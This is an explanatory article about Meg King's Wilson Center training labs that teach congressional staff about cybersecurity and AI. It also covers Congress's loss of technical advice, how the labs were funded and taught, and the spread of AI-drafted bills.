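# Meg King: technology training for Congress and her views on AI policy

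## Who is Meg King, and what problem in Congress did she try to solve?

Meg King is an American specialist in technology policy who created the Technology Labs, free six-week courses that teach government staff how new technologies work. She ran them at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars (the Wilson Center), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington chartered by Congress. She also directed the center's Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP). The first course, on cybersecurity, opened to congressional staff in January 2016, and a course on artificial intelligence came later. King now works for the chip company NVIDIA.

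King's work bears on AI policy because congressional aides took her courses. Members of Congress vote on AI bills, but aides draft the text, write questions for hearings and sift through what lobbyists bring in, and many of them have no technical training. King tried to teach the aides Congress already had. People disagree about whether that was the right thing to fix, depending on what they think the aides lack.

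### From Capitol Hill to NVIDIA

King began her career as a research assistant on homeland security at the Center for the Study of the Presidency. Between 2008 and 2011, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Meg King*, she handled legislation as a senior aide to the chair of the intelligence subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. The chair was Jane Harman, a California Democrat who later led the Wilson Center.

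The Wilson Center, her former employer, credits King with work on two bills from those years in its biography *Meg King*. It credits her with shepherding the Reducing Over-Classification Act, a law against needless secrecy in federal agencies, which President Obama signed in 2010, and with negotiating the introduction of the House version of a cybersecurity bill, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, key parts of which became law in 2015. This is an employer's account of an employee, and public records rarely show an aide's part in a bill. Still, the cybersecurity bill had King negotiating legal text about computer networks, as her later students would.

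She then managed international projects for the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which works with other countries to secure dangerous weapons and materials. There she developed the strategy for a new program in sub-Saharan Africa to address gaps in digital and physical security at high-risk facilities.

An undated World Economic Forum entry lists King as director of the Wilson Center's Digital Futures Project and strategic and national security adviser to the center's president. By October 2021 she was director of STIP. She later became a senior executive at the Department of Homeland Security and is now director of technology policy and strategic engagement at NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's author page *Meg King*. Neither employer's biography includes the dates she left the Wilson Center or started the two later jobs. King built her courses before she joined NVIDIA,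 which has a large commercial stake in AI rules, so the company's positions don't show what she thought at the Wilson Center.

### How Congress gets technical advice

Congress has many sources of advice. Each member has personal staff, and each committee has staff from both parties. Some agencies work only for Congress, including the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which compiles background research, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines how federal programs perform. Executive departments, universities, think tanks and lobbyists also offer advice, often without being asked.

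*Building a 21st Century Congress*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on the views of more than 140 people, including former members, aides, scientists and lobbyists, on how these sources work in practice. Committee staff judge technical claims and know whom to call. CRS is quick, and good on the history of earlier bills. Executive branch staff have the deepest technical knowledge, and aides often consult them before drafting. Lobbyists push their clients' views, but the interviewees said they also teach aides the subject itself.

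For two decades Congress also had an office for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which was created in 1972 and produced some 750 reports before it closed. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), the head of a committee would ask for a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. The responses ranged from quick reactions to long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella, in a 2023 report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, give an example from the Clean Air Act debates of the 1980s and 1990s. OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and supplied modeling expertise so that a House and a Senate committee could see what different provisions of the law would do.

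In 1995 the new Republican majority, led by Newt Gingrich, defunded the office as part of a drive for smaller government. Other sources of advice shrank too. The Brennan Center reports that GAO lost nearly 35 percent of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and CRS lost more than 27 percent. The staff of the House science committee fell by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. CRS also stopped lending its experts to committees.

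The loss of those jobs was partly a loss of trusted advice. In research that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, aides of both parties trusted the support agencies, and even the most ideological aides trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their own politics. The Wilson Center was an outside think tank, but its congressional charter and nonpartisan brief may have given it some of the same trust, which would help explain why it was a plausible place for a school for aides.

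### How wide the expertise gap is

The expertise gap is the difference between the technical knowledge that members of Congress and their staff have and what they need to legislate and conduct oversight. It is easier to illustrate than to measure, and much of the survey evidence seems to come from a single poll of senior congressional aides, which the Brennan Center dates to 2016. In that poll, 81 percent of aides rated it "very important" to be able to get good policy advice from experts without a party allegiance, but just 24 percent called themselves "very satisfied" with the access they had.

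*American competitiveness requires a smarter Congress* (2019), by Grumet and Johnson, the heads of two Washington policy groups, appears to use the same poll, dated to 2017, but describes the 24 percent as aides who think staff have *enough* access to expertise. That is not quite the same thing, since an aide who is fairly satisfied falls outside the 24 percent without feeling short of advice. The paper also reports that only 15 percent thought staff had the knowledge, skills and abilities to support members in their official duties. It does not give the number of aides who answered, and the questions concerned policy expertise in general, not AI. The poll is decent evidence that senior aides felt underequipped about ten years ago, but it doesn't show much about how well they understood technology.

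Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" for the border, made up of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built and had not adequately tested. Signs of trouble were visible by 2007, but according to the Brennan Center, nobody seems to have raised them in oversight. Congress relied instead on Boeing's own claims, including testimony that the fence would use "proven technology". Asking where it had been proven, and by whom, would have helped and required no engineering degree. In 2016, the year of King's first course, legislators of both parties drafted a bill that would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption on phones, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To see the problem in that bill's text, an aide had to know roughly how encryption works.

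Kornberg and Kinsella also cite a study in which bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times more likely than others to get out of committee. This is weaker support than it looks, since a committee with enough staff to cite research probably also has enough staff to move a bill.

By 2026 the supply of advice had partly recovered. GAO's technology team had grown from 49 people when it was set up in 2019 to 157 by August 2023. But demand had grown too. Transformer cites a draft federal framework for the most advanced AI models that runs to nearly 270 pages, and 1,346 AI bills in 48 state legislatures in one year. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff, told the publication that aides keep asking him for help because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no further direction. Companies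 are willing to help these aides. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the previous year and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI.

### King's diagnosis

King traced the problem further back than most of these critics did, to how aides feel about the subject. In January 2016, during the first session of the Cybersecurity Lab, she told Nextgov/FCW for *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* that people find cybersecurity scary because it is technology, and they may not understand how the technology works. "It's that scary factor that we are trying to remove," she said.

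The remark implies that people fear technology when they do not know how it works. That fear presumably leads an aide to leave the subject to somebody else. If so, the remedy is to explain how the technology works, and the course began with how networks work and how an attack unfolds. King also thought aides were interested. She called the response to the course good, and Nextgov/FCW reported a waiting list for later sessions. The waiting list shows that some aides wanted to learn, but it is less useful for testing the explanation about fear, because the most frightened aides presumably did not apply.

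King's picture of the typical aide matches at least one first-hand account. Roll Call's *You have 48 hours to become a tech expert* (2019) is by a former aide who arrived in Congress in the fall of 2015 with an English degree and legal training, and immediately took charge of a House Judiciary portfolio full of technology questions. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, described the same problem without mentioning fear. He told The Fulcrum that without technical expertise "it's hard to know when you're being stonewalled." A calm aide can still fail to notice that a witness has dodged a question, as the border fence example suggests. King's courses could both reduce fear and help aides recognize evasion, but a course that only removed fear would not have solved the problem Moore described.

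By 2021 King was making the case for AI. On October 22 of that year she was a guest on the podcast *In AI We Trust?* with Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI governance. Vogel (2021) titled the half-hour episode "Who is ensuring policy makers are able to 'speak AI'?" The phrase "speak AI" suits the aim of King's courses and has become attached to her, but it comes from the episode's title. EqualAI's *Meg King of the Wilson Center* summarizes the topics as her recent testimony to Congress, the goals of her work, and what the United States could learn from AI policies abroad.

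To "speak AI", an aide needs to know at least two terms, "machine learning" and "neural network". Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a spam filter, for example, programmers collect thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the marks. A neural network is a common kind of model, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Training sets the weights, and a large network has billions of them, so even the engineers who built it often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

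### Training compared with the other remedies

The most ambitious alternative is to bring back the OTA. This looked close in 2019, when the House Appropriations Committee moved to restart the office, a select committee on modernizing Congress unanimously backed the idea, and members of both parties introduced a bill in both chambers. Seven years later the office is still closed. Cost does not explain this well. The OTA cost $22 million a year at the end, about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves, who has long argued for its revival, told Transformer that a modern version would need closer to $100 million, which is still a tiny part of the federal budget. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a former CRS employee, thinks Congress does not seem to want the office, because voters already assume Congress is overstaffed and few politicians want to argue otherwise. Germany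 kept its equivalent, and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

The Belfer Center recommends that Congress also hire specialists directly, but it acknowledges the obstacles. People usually enter a congressional office through an internship, often unpaid, which does not attract people with doctorates. Pay is the larger problem, since AI companies offer salaries and stock that no legislature can match. The people who know most therefore tend to work for firms with an interest in what Congress decides. Hammond's example is NVIDIA, King's current employer, which has many chip experts and a financial interest in the rules on chip sales.

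Fellowships get around the pay problem by placing outside experts in Congress temporarily. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, came to Washington on a science fellowship and advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff, 2026). TechCongress places equal numbers of fellows with Democrats and Republicans to write memos, do research and staff hearings. People whom the Belfer Center consulted praised fellows as translators and reality checkers. But fellows leave when their terms end, and critics object that some programs have ties to the technology industry. Kosar broadly supports fellowships but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise that it could hire itself.

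Another option is to train existing staff through courses, but somebody has to pay for them and choose the teachers. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), run by the university's institute for human-centered AI, brought aides to California for three days in August 2026. Its fifteen sessions, most of them with Stanford academics, covered subjects from data and chips to AI agents and the law. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at one of the dinners. The hosts' welcome note told the aides that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. That may well be true, but a university would be expected to say so to the people who write budgets. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, offers congressional staff a course called AI 101, which covers the history of AI, its common terms, and distinctions such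 as that between AI and machine learning. Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions advised on the curriculum, and Google is the lead financial sponsor. A sponsor has more to gain from influencing which risks and laws a course covers than from slanting its definitions.

King's courses belong in this last group. They lasted six weeks, which gave aides time to go back to work, run into a difficulty and return with a question. They also didn't require members of Congress to vote more money for their own institution, as a new office or a bigger payroll would. The Belfer Center describes such votes as politically challenging.

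Critics can answer that this convenience is itself the problem. Aides leave quickly, largely because of low pay, and take what they learned with them. Those who stay are short of time. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech* argues against relying on the OTA alone, because Congress has to fix its staffing problem first and the OTA is "only a tool." The argument applies more strongly to a six-week course, which adds no staff and, unlike the OTA, produces no analysis. A cheap course may even do some harm if it lets Congress feel that it has dealt with the matter.

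The best reply starts from the Harvard finding that the core problem is the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. Every other remedy depends on staff who can understand the advice they receive. Aides would have to read a revived OTA's reports, and a fellow's memo has to persuade a chief of staff. On this view, literacy means knowing which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, and a generalist can learn that in weeks. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, took a similar view when it placed an AI policy fellow in Representative Don Beyer's office in August 2026. In the announcement, *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, O'Keefe (2026) wrote that members need not be experts in AI, but that they and their staff should be fluent in it.

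The reply works for a case like the border fence, where one skeptical question to Boeing might have saved a good deal of money. But for the Clean Air Act, the committees needed people who could model the effects of a provision, and no six-week course can teach that. The reply also leaves the problem of turnover unsolved. If aides keep leaving, a program like King's has to run indefinitely to train their replacements, and a funder has to pay for the same introductory lessons every year.

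## How did the Technology Labs begin with cybersecurity?

The Technology Labs grew out of a course on foreign policy. In November 2012 the Hewlett Foundation gave the Wilson Center $100,000 to pilot a Congressional Foreign Policy School. Hewlett's grant record, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars* (2012), describes two sessions of six to eight weeks for twenty to twenty-five staff, with a study trip each year. The reasoning was that members of Congress rely on their aides for foreign policy, but the aides often know too little about it. Three years later the Cybersecurity Lab used almost the same plan and the same reasoning.

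Accounts differ on who started the Technology Labs. NVIDIA's author page for King says that she founded them in 2015, and the Wilson Center's *Program Staff* page also calls her their founder. But Nextgov/FCW reported in January 2016 that Jane Harman, then head of the center, initiated the idea after the foreign policy program attracted interest on Capitol Hill. Both accounts could be true if Harman proposed a similar program on cybersecurity and King developed the course, which she was running when the article appeared. The dates are also consistent, since the funding came in November 2015 and teaching started in January 2016. The news report is probably the better source on the origin of the idea, because it dates from the lab's first month and the biographies came later. It is still fair to call King the founder if that means she set up the course, not that she invented the format.

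### Who paid for the lab

The Hewlett Foundation paid for this course too. On November 17, 2015, it awarded the Wilson Center $400,000 over two years. According to its 2015 grant record, the money was meant to build Congress's capacity on cybersecurity in a nonpartisan way, by teaching the fundamentals to non-expert policymakers. The foundation also wanted to help future cybersecurity leaders in the legislative branch and connect them in a lasting network. It added $45,000 for three months on August 29, 2017, and $305,000 for another two years on February 16, 2018, according to its records for those years, bringing the total to $750,000.

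Between the first grant and the second, the foundation received advice against the kind of training the Cybersecurity Lab provided, which taught technology to policy people. Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), a review the foundation had commissioned of its cybersecurity grants, drew on interviews with more than 30 academics, officials, advocates and company staff. Nearly all of those who raised the subject thought it easier, cheaper and more effective to teach policy to technical people than technology to policy people. One political insider wished that funders would stop trying to make "poli-sci majors and lawyers savvy on cyber" and train mathematicians and engineers in policy instead.

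The objection is a good one if the aim is to give Congress experts, but it is weaker against a course that only tries to help aides use expert advice. Academics were also the largest group of interviewees, and some may have been inclined to favor sending technical people to Washington. The foundation kept funding the lab after the review, so it evidently did not think the objection was reason enough to stop.

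Later funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose focus areas include the potential risks of advanced AI. In 2021 it recommended $291,214 for the Wilson Center to pilot an AI policy training program, and a two-year grant followed in January 2022. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* lists the second grant as $2,011,251, while Open Philanthropy has also given the figure as $2,023,322. Either amount is more than two and a half times the total of Hewlett's three grants for the Cybersecurity Lab.

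### Six weeks of classes

The course was mainly for mid- and senior-level congressional staff, though the Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* page also invited "exceptional rising leaders" who worked for other U.S. policymakers. Applicants had to understand the legislative process well and want a career in national security policy, but they did not have to handle technology for their office. According to the Wilson Center's *FAQ* for the labs, each session would take no more than 25 people, and those working on the Hill would get strong preference in the Cybersecurity Lab. A member of Congress could write the letter of recommendation, or a chief of staff could if the member had no time.

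Choosing people who wanted a security career was a sensible response to turnover, because the government still gets some use from the training if an aide moves to a committee or a federal department.

Technologists and scholars led the seminars, which covered how networks work and what defends them, who the main attackers are and what tools they use, and what government, companies and others each do to prevent or respond to an attack. The last subject is probably the closest to an aide's daily work, because a cybersecurity bill usually has to settle who must protect a system, who must report a break-in and which agency takes charge.

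Every week also included a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through an invented crisis without touching a real network. The organizers split the class into groups and gave each one a scenario to role-play, with an emphasis on the legislative branch. Congress doesn't fight off attacks itself, but it can demand a briefing, call a hearing, find money or draft a change in the law. Aides therefore had to connect technical facts from the seminar with those powers.

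A social hour followed class. The Wilson Center describes the hour's purpose in the later labs as letting participants discuss the week's material outside a classroom, compare it with their own work and get to know one another. The Hewlett Foundation evaluation gives some reason to think this time was valuable. Former policymakers told the evaluators that they had almost no time to read papers and got most outside advice by calling someone they trusted. One influential figure skipped the formal sessions at conferences and went only to the dinners. Interviewees gave the highest ratings to small gatherings, usually of no more than 30 people, where the same group met repeatedly. The lab shared these features but, unlike most of those groups, did not have the explicit aim of producing policy proposals.

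Participants could also consult the 150 scholars, academics and policymakers from around the world, whom the Wilson Center hosts each year. Presumably few of them specialize in computer security, but an aide trying to understand a Russian or Chinese hacking campaign may need a Russia or China specialist as much as an engineer. Anyone who attended at least five of the six sessions joined an alumni network with private briefings, workshops and study trips, which gave busy aides a reason to keep attending.

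### From northern Virginia to Seattle

Some of the teaching took place near Washington. Travel records collected by LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, list visits to "key technology sites" in Arlington, Sterling and Culpeper, Virginia, costing $49 per person. The Wilson Center sponsored the trips. The members of Congress who approved them included Democrats Jerry Nadler and Ted Lieu and Republicans Doug Lamborn and Joe Barton.

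In August 2017 the lab went to Seattle for the first time, hosted by the University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies. The school's *48-hour cybersecurity bootcamp at UW* (2017) lists the program for August 9 and 10. The twelve participants came from offices representing seven states, the Senate commerce committee, the House oversight committee and the military academy at West Point. Boeing spoke to them about aviation security. Microsoft covered cybercrime, the security of internet-connected devices and its proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a set of international rules to protect civilians from cyberattacks by governments. Amazon discussed connected devices and artificial intelligence.

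The participants also heard from professors of law, computer science, information science and international studies. Agnes Kirk, Washington State's chief information security officer, briefed them on the state's difficulties with data security. They also talked with leaders of a federal research laboratory and a regional economic body. A grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, helped pay for the event.

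Two days cannot have left much time for any of this. But the aides met people who build and defend large systems and could ask them questions alongside colleagues from other offices, which gave the visit an advantage over a seminar in Washington.

### Congress at DEF CON

DEF CON, a hacker conference held every summer in Las Vegas, was a less obvious place to send congressional aides. People there break into voting machines and medical devices, often to show the manufacturers their flaws. FBI agents have made arrests around the event, and attendees have long played a game called "spot the fed".

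*How to Join in on the Cybersecurity Policy Conversation at DEF CON* (Hand, 2019), a write-up of a podcast with King, reports that the Wilson Center took about 15 staffers in 2018. Travel records support part of this. CNS Maryland's *Congressional Travel Explorer* shows that the Wilson Center and the Hewlett Foundation paid for aides to Representatives Andy Biggs of Arizona and Roger Williams of Texas to be in Las Vegas from August 9 to 11, 2018. Both members are Republicans, which is notable because Hewlett's evaluators had warned that the cybersecurity experts it funded leaned left and struggled to reach conservatives.

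That September, the center also held Hack the Capitol in its own building with ICS Village and the National Security Institute at George Mason University. The two-day event featured hackers' demonstrations for a non-technical audience and focused on the computers that run industrial equipment.

In 2019 members of Congress joined the Las Vegas program. On August 9 Harman, listed on the schedule under the hacker name "Surfer Jane", appeared with Representatives Jim Langevin and Ted Lieu in a 45-minute session. According to InfoconDB's *Hacking Congress* (2019), it simulated a national crisis loosely based on NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017. In the scenario an isolated technical fault grows until it affects millions of people and several industries, and the audience has to work out who is in charge and how they should cooperate. Jen Ellis of the security company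 Rapid7 and Cris Thomas of IBM, a veteran hacker, joined the politicians on stage. The session applied the idea behind the lab's weekly exercises to sitting legislators. Inside Cybersecurity's *Current, former lawmakers urge ‘hacker’ community to engage with Congress* reported that the three politicians also asked for help with election security and other business that had stalled in Congress.

King said on the podcast that some senior staff on the earlier trip "were blown away" by what they had been missing, including the chance to sit beside a security researcher and learn how to hack a car. Hand adds that these aides went home and spoke enthusiastically to their bosses about it, and that many good ideas from the conference made their way into work on the Hill. The write-up names no bill, hearing or letter that resulted. It also first appeared on the blog of Rapid7, which produced the podcast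 and employed one of the 2019 panelists, so it is closer to promotion than to an independent check.

The presence of members in 2019 does not settle the question either. Langevin had already been to DEF CON with Representative Will Hurd, where the two urged more than 2,000 hackers to talk to their local representatives. An Atlantic Council official moderated that event, which The Parallax covered. Lieu has a computer science degree, as Fox News' *Keys to open US voting machines are widely available online* noted, and may have needed little persuading. The Wilson Center was also only one of several groups involved. CNN's *Lawmakers embrace hackers in Vegas as 2020 election looms* (2019) reported that the conference's organizers expected more members of Congress and officials than ever before, along with dozens of staffers. The records show that aides went, and King's account makes it plausible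 that some came back enthusiastic, but her claim about their later work rests on her word and Rapid7's.

### Learning from the companies that Congress regulates

Boeing, Microsoft and Amazon all have a stake in what Congress decides, and in Seattle they taught the people who help it decide. Boeing was also the contractor on the border fence that Congress had failed to question hard enough. Hewlett's own evaluation gives more reason for concern. Almost all its interviewees said that companies already influenced cybersecurity policy through many routes and often crowded out other views, and more than half of those who commented on the effect of this influence thought it was harmful on balance. A former official who had moved to industry regretted that he and his colleagues always had to put their company's interests first, even when their candid opinion would have been more useful.

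A cybersecurity course would struggle to do without technology companies, though. Companies own many of the networks that attackers target, and their engineers know things about those attacks that a professor may not. Aides will meet the companies anyway. In July 2017, a month before the Wilson Center's trip to Seattle, Microsoft paid for an aide to Representative Bennie Thompson to spend three days there. The Wilson Center's trip at least had some foundation funding, and its program also included people who did not work for Microsoft.

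The content of a session also matters. Microsoft's commercial interest does little harm when the company explains how criminals take over computers. But its Digital Geneva Convention was a policy proposal, so aides hearing about it needed to hear someone argue against it.

The lab's main safeguard was to draw its speakers from companies, government and nonprofit groups. In Seattle, the speakers included academics and public officials, who could in principle correct a company's account. But all the organizations that met the aides belonged to the Jackson School's cybersecurity working group, and the published program names no privacy or consumer group. DEF CON probably did more to balance the companies, since an independent researcher who has hacked a car has no reason to protect its manufacturer. But both security experts on the 2019 panel there worked for companies that sell security services.

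The Wilson Center's description of the weekly seminars lists the sectors the speakers came from, but not which speakers shared a session. Aides would learn more from hearing a company's engineer and a critic answer the same question. If the engineer speaks in the second week and the critic in the fifth, the aides have to remember the first argument and spot the conflict themselves, which is hard for beginners.

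## What did the AI Lab teach, and did it work?

The AI Lab used the Cybersecurity Lab's format to teach AI. It probably began between mid-2018 and mid-2019. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy began supporting a series of "in-depth AI policy seminars" at the Wilson Center, with a first grant of $400,000 over two years. A year later Buchanan (2019), in *Export Control Reform Implementation*, told the Senate Banking Committee that he taught introductory classes on AI and cybersecurity to congressional staff at the center. By June 2020 the Wilson Center (2020) was announcing its sixth AI series. The grant record does not use the name "AI Lab", but the subject and dates fit. A separate Anticipatory Intelligence (AI) Lab in the center's technology program, directed by Eleonore Pauwels, was a research group rather than a course for aides.

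Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, is one of the few teachers whose name is public. His testimony gives some idea of how he explained AI to lawmakers. He compared machine learning to teaching a child by example rather than with exact instructions, and broke it down into data, an algorithm that sets how the system learns, and computing power. He used this breakdown to answer the senators' question about export controls. He argued that controls would do little for algorithms, which researchers post online, or for data, which companies already guard, but that a government can stop chips at a border because they are physical goods. An aide who remembers the three ingredients can follow that argument and dispute it. From 2021 to 2025 Buchanan worked in the White House, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*, he coordinated the Biden administration's actions on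 AI.

### Who got in, and what they studied

The admission rules, including the cap of 25 people, were much the same as the Cybersecurity Lab's. According to the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ*, the preference for people working on the Hill extended to fellows and officials on loan from federal agencies. Anyone who had sent a letter of recommendation for the foreign policy program or the Cybersecurity Lab could reuse it, so the center evidently expected some of the same people to come back.

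In 2020 the classes covered the basics: what machine learning is, how neural networks work, what autonomous systems can do, who the main players are and what AI means for national security. A later version of the course, which the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* page describes alongside its 2024 schedule, had separate sessions on China, on bias and transparency, and on hands-on data science. The Wilson Center's plan for summer 2025 had no session with "bias" in its title and added one on "computational governance". A full series came to twelve hours, taught in two-hour classes on Friday afternoons.

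The sessions were off the record, so an aide could ask a basic question without embarrassing the office, and a company engineer could speak more frankly than at a hearing. But outsiders cannot check what the speakers told the aides, which matters because some of the speakers came from industry.

The pandemic moved the course online in the summer of 2020, with six Friday classes between June 12 and July 24. The executive branch series was still virtual in fall 2022, and the 2024 schedule had four sessions at the center and two on Zoom. Video calls made attendance easier but presumably weakened the social hour, which the Cybersecurity Lab had treated as part of the course.

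The separate series for executive branch staff was still in preparation in December 2020. King described it as part of the program when she testified to a House task force on AI in October 2021. She also told the members that the center would offer them individual training the following month, but her statement does not show whether any of them attended.

The AI Lab kept the Cybersecurity Lab's alumni network, with the same attendance rule. Its graduates could also take later "masterclasses", and the 2022 graduates got a certificate to display on LinkedIn. The later classes may have been worth more than the certificate because AI changes quickly.

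### A bill, a monster and a late package

King described three of the course's exercises in her testimony. In one, participants used a language model to draft a bill. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Bills suit this method because they follow a rigid form, with definitions, numbered sections and stock phrases. King cited the result as an example of AI working "spectacularly", though a draft that follows this form can still have effects its sponsor never intended.

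The second exercise went wrong when participants loaded an image into a publicly available generative adversarial network and it produced a distorted monster instead of a human being. This kind of system trains two neural networks against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first improves until the second can no longer reliably tell the difference. The system learns patterns from its training images, not rules such as that a face has two eyes, so it can fail badly on an input that differs from those images. King did not explain why this image caused trouble, but the lesson for an aide is that a successful demonstration shows only how a system handles the inputs its makers chose.

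In the third exercise, participants used a toy model of a supply chain to predict whether a package would arrive on time, and why. They tried to improve the prediction by changing variables such as the product's weight and the month of purchase. King said the point was to study why accuracy levels matter.

Suppose that 90 of 100 packages arrive on time and 10 arrive late. A model that always predicts "on time" is 90 percent accurate but never identifies a late package. Now suppose that a second model uses weight and month to flag 20 packages as likely to be late. Eight of them are late and 12 are false alarms.

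| Invented example, 100 packages | Always "on time" | Uses weight and month |
|---|---|---|
| Late packages found, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |

The second model is less accurate but more useful for most purposes. How much more useful depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed late package costs a company $50 and a false alarm costs $5, the first model's errors cost $500 and the second's cost $160. But if each false alarm cost more than about $33, the first model would be cheaper. Nobody can calculate which mistakes matter most, and in government that is often a political choice.

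The exercise is easy to apply to oversight. If one benefit claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a vendor can reach 99 percent accuracy with software that never flags anything. An aide who has done the package exercise would know to ask how many of the fraudulent claims the software catches and how many honest claimants it flags. A model can also predict a delay correctly without revealing much about the cause. It may predict delays in December because earlier December orders ran late, even if it has no variables for snow or holiday staffing.

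### The "first ever AI-drafted legislation"

King told the task force that the drafting exercise had produced "the first ever AI-drafted legislation". Others have made a similar claim about a resolution written by ChatGPT that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in January 2023. Lieu had taken part in the Wilson Center's hacking session at DEF CON in 2019. Akin Gump's *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023) identifies the resolution as H. Res. 66 and gives his prompt, which told ChatGPT that it was Lieu and asked for a resolution supporting congressional attention to AI. According to TIME, he did not need to edit the result.

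King's claim came more than a year earlier, so Lieu's resolution was not the first text of its kind. But King was describing a classroom draft and did not say that any member had introduced it, while Lieu's resolution was a formal measure before the House. Both could be firsts, although King's is almost impossible to verify because anyone with access to a language model could have tried the same thing in private. "Legislation" is also a loose term for both texts. A House resolution of this sort expresses an opinion and does not become law.

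Using AI for congressional work was still a novelty at the time. Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) reported that in the same week, Representative Jake Auchincloss read out a one-minute speech written by ChatGPT, which he described as a call to action. By 2026 such use had become routine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers and aides were using AI to prepare hearing questions and draft amendments. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defense bill. Luna said the aide had used the chatbot for a summary, not for the amendment itself.

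Much of this text ends up with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, the lawyers who turn members' ideas into statutory language. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which draws on reporting by Politico, quotes a person who had advised the office as saying that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves. The mistakes are small and easy to miss. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A draft might also define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a program. Some drafts also cite existing law incorrectly.

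The effect of AI on the office's workload is less clear than the headline suggests. Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests, but that covered only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over its first 13 months, requests rose 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Any extra burden therefore probably comes from the time each draft takes, and the evidence for that is mostly accounts from people around the office. Its head, Warren Burke, testified in March that he was "bracing" for AI to add to the work, and that outside text often takes much longer to revise whether a person or a computer wrote it. The office has 78 attorneys, 58 percent of whom have served there for less than ten years. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

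TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) blames poor AI-drafted bills on the way people use the tools. Asking a chatbot to turn an idea straight into a bill usually produces a poor result, but an aide who goes back and forth with it might recover some of the drafting skill that Congress has lost. This seems right, if limited, and it makes King's exercise look more relevant now than in 2021, but also incomplete. Anybody can see that a monster is not a person, but an aide needs someone who knows tax law to see that a tax credit should have been a deduction. A drafting exercise today should therefore end with a legislative lawyer marking up the draft.

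### What the evidence of success amounts to

In its 2020 announcement, the center quoted two former participants by first name. Allison called the course "some of the best training I've ever received" and praised the experts and the networking. Ryan said it had helped his office decide which AI matters to prioritize and whether to sponsor particular bills. Ryan's comment is more valuable because it describes a change in an office's work. But the center chose both quotations to advertise the course, and Ryan did not name a bill or explain how his office would have decided otherwise.

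The Wilson Center counted more than 1,200 government staff who took part in the Technology Labs since 2016. That total covers every subject and both branches, so it isn't a count of congressional aides who studied AI. At 25 people a series, reaching 1,200 would take 48 full classes, which is plausible over nine years with several courses running. The figure shows that the program lasted and that people kept giving up their Friday afternoons to attend. It doesn't measure what they remembered a year later or how many had since left government.

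Some graduates did reach positions where the training could matter. In 2019 Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich founded the Senate AI Caucus, and the Wilson Center's *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern* reports that two graduates of the Labs staffed it. At an event in December 2020, Portman's adviser Sam Mulopulos said that all the caucus's initiatives stood to become law by the end of that Congress. This is probably the best evidence of influence the center has offered, but an aide who already works on AI is more likely to sign up for a course on it, and those bills might have passed anyway.

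Open Philanthropy, the main funder, was evidently satisfied. After the 2018 grant, it recommended $368,440 in February 2020 and $496,540 that June. With the two later grants for AI policy training, the total comes to almost $3.6 million. Open Philanthropy presumably saw more of the program than outsiders could, but its published reasons are about what it believed the seminars could do rather than measured results. Its aims also went beyond teaching. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* says that the series could raise the salience of AI policy in Washington and help "empower one or more influential thinkers" there. The introductory topics were mostly about how AI works, who uses it, and security. They give little sign of the focus on dangers that one might expect from a funder concerned about advanced AI.

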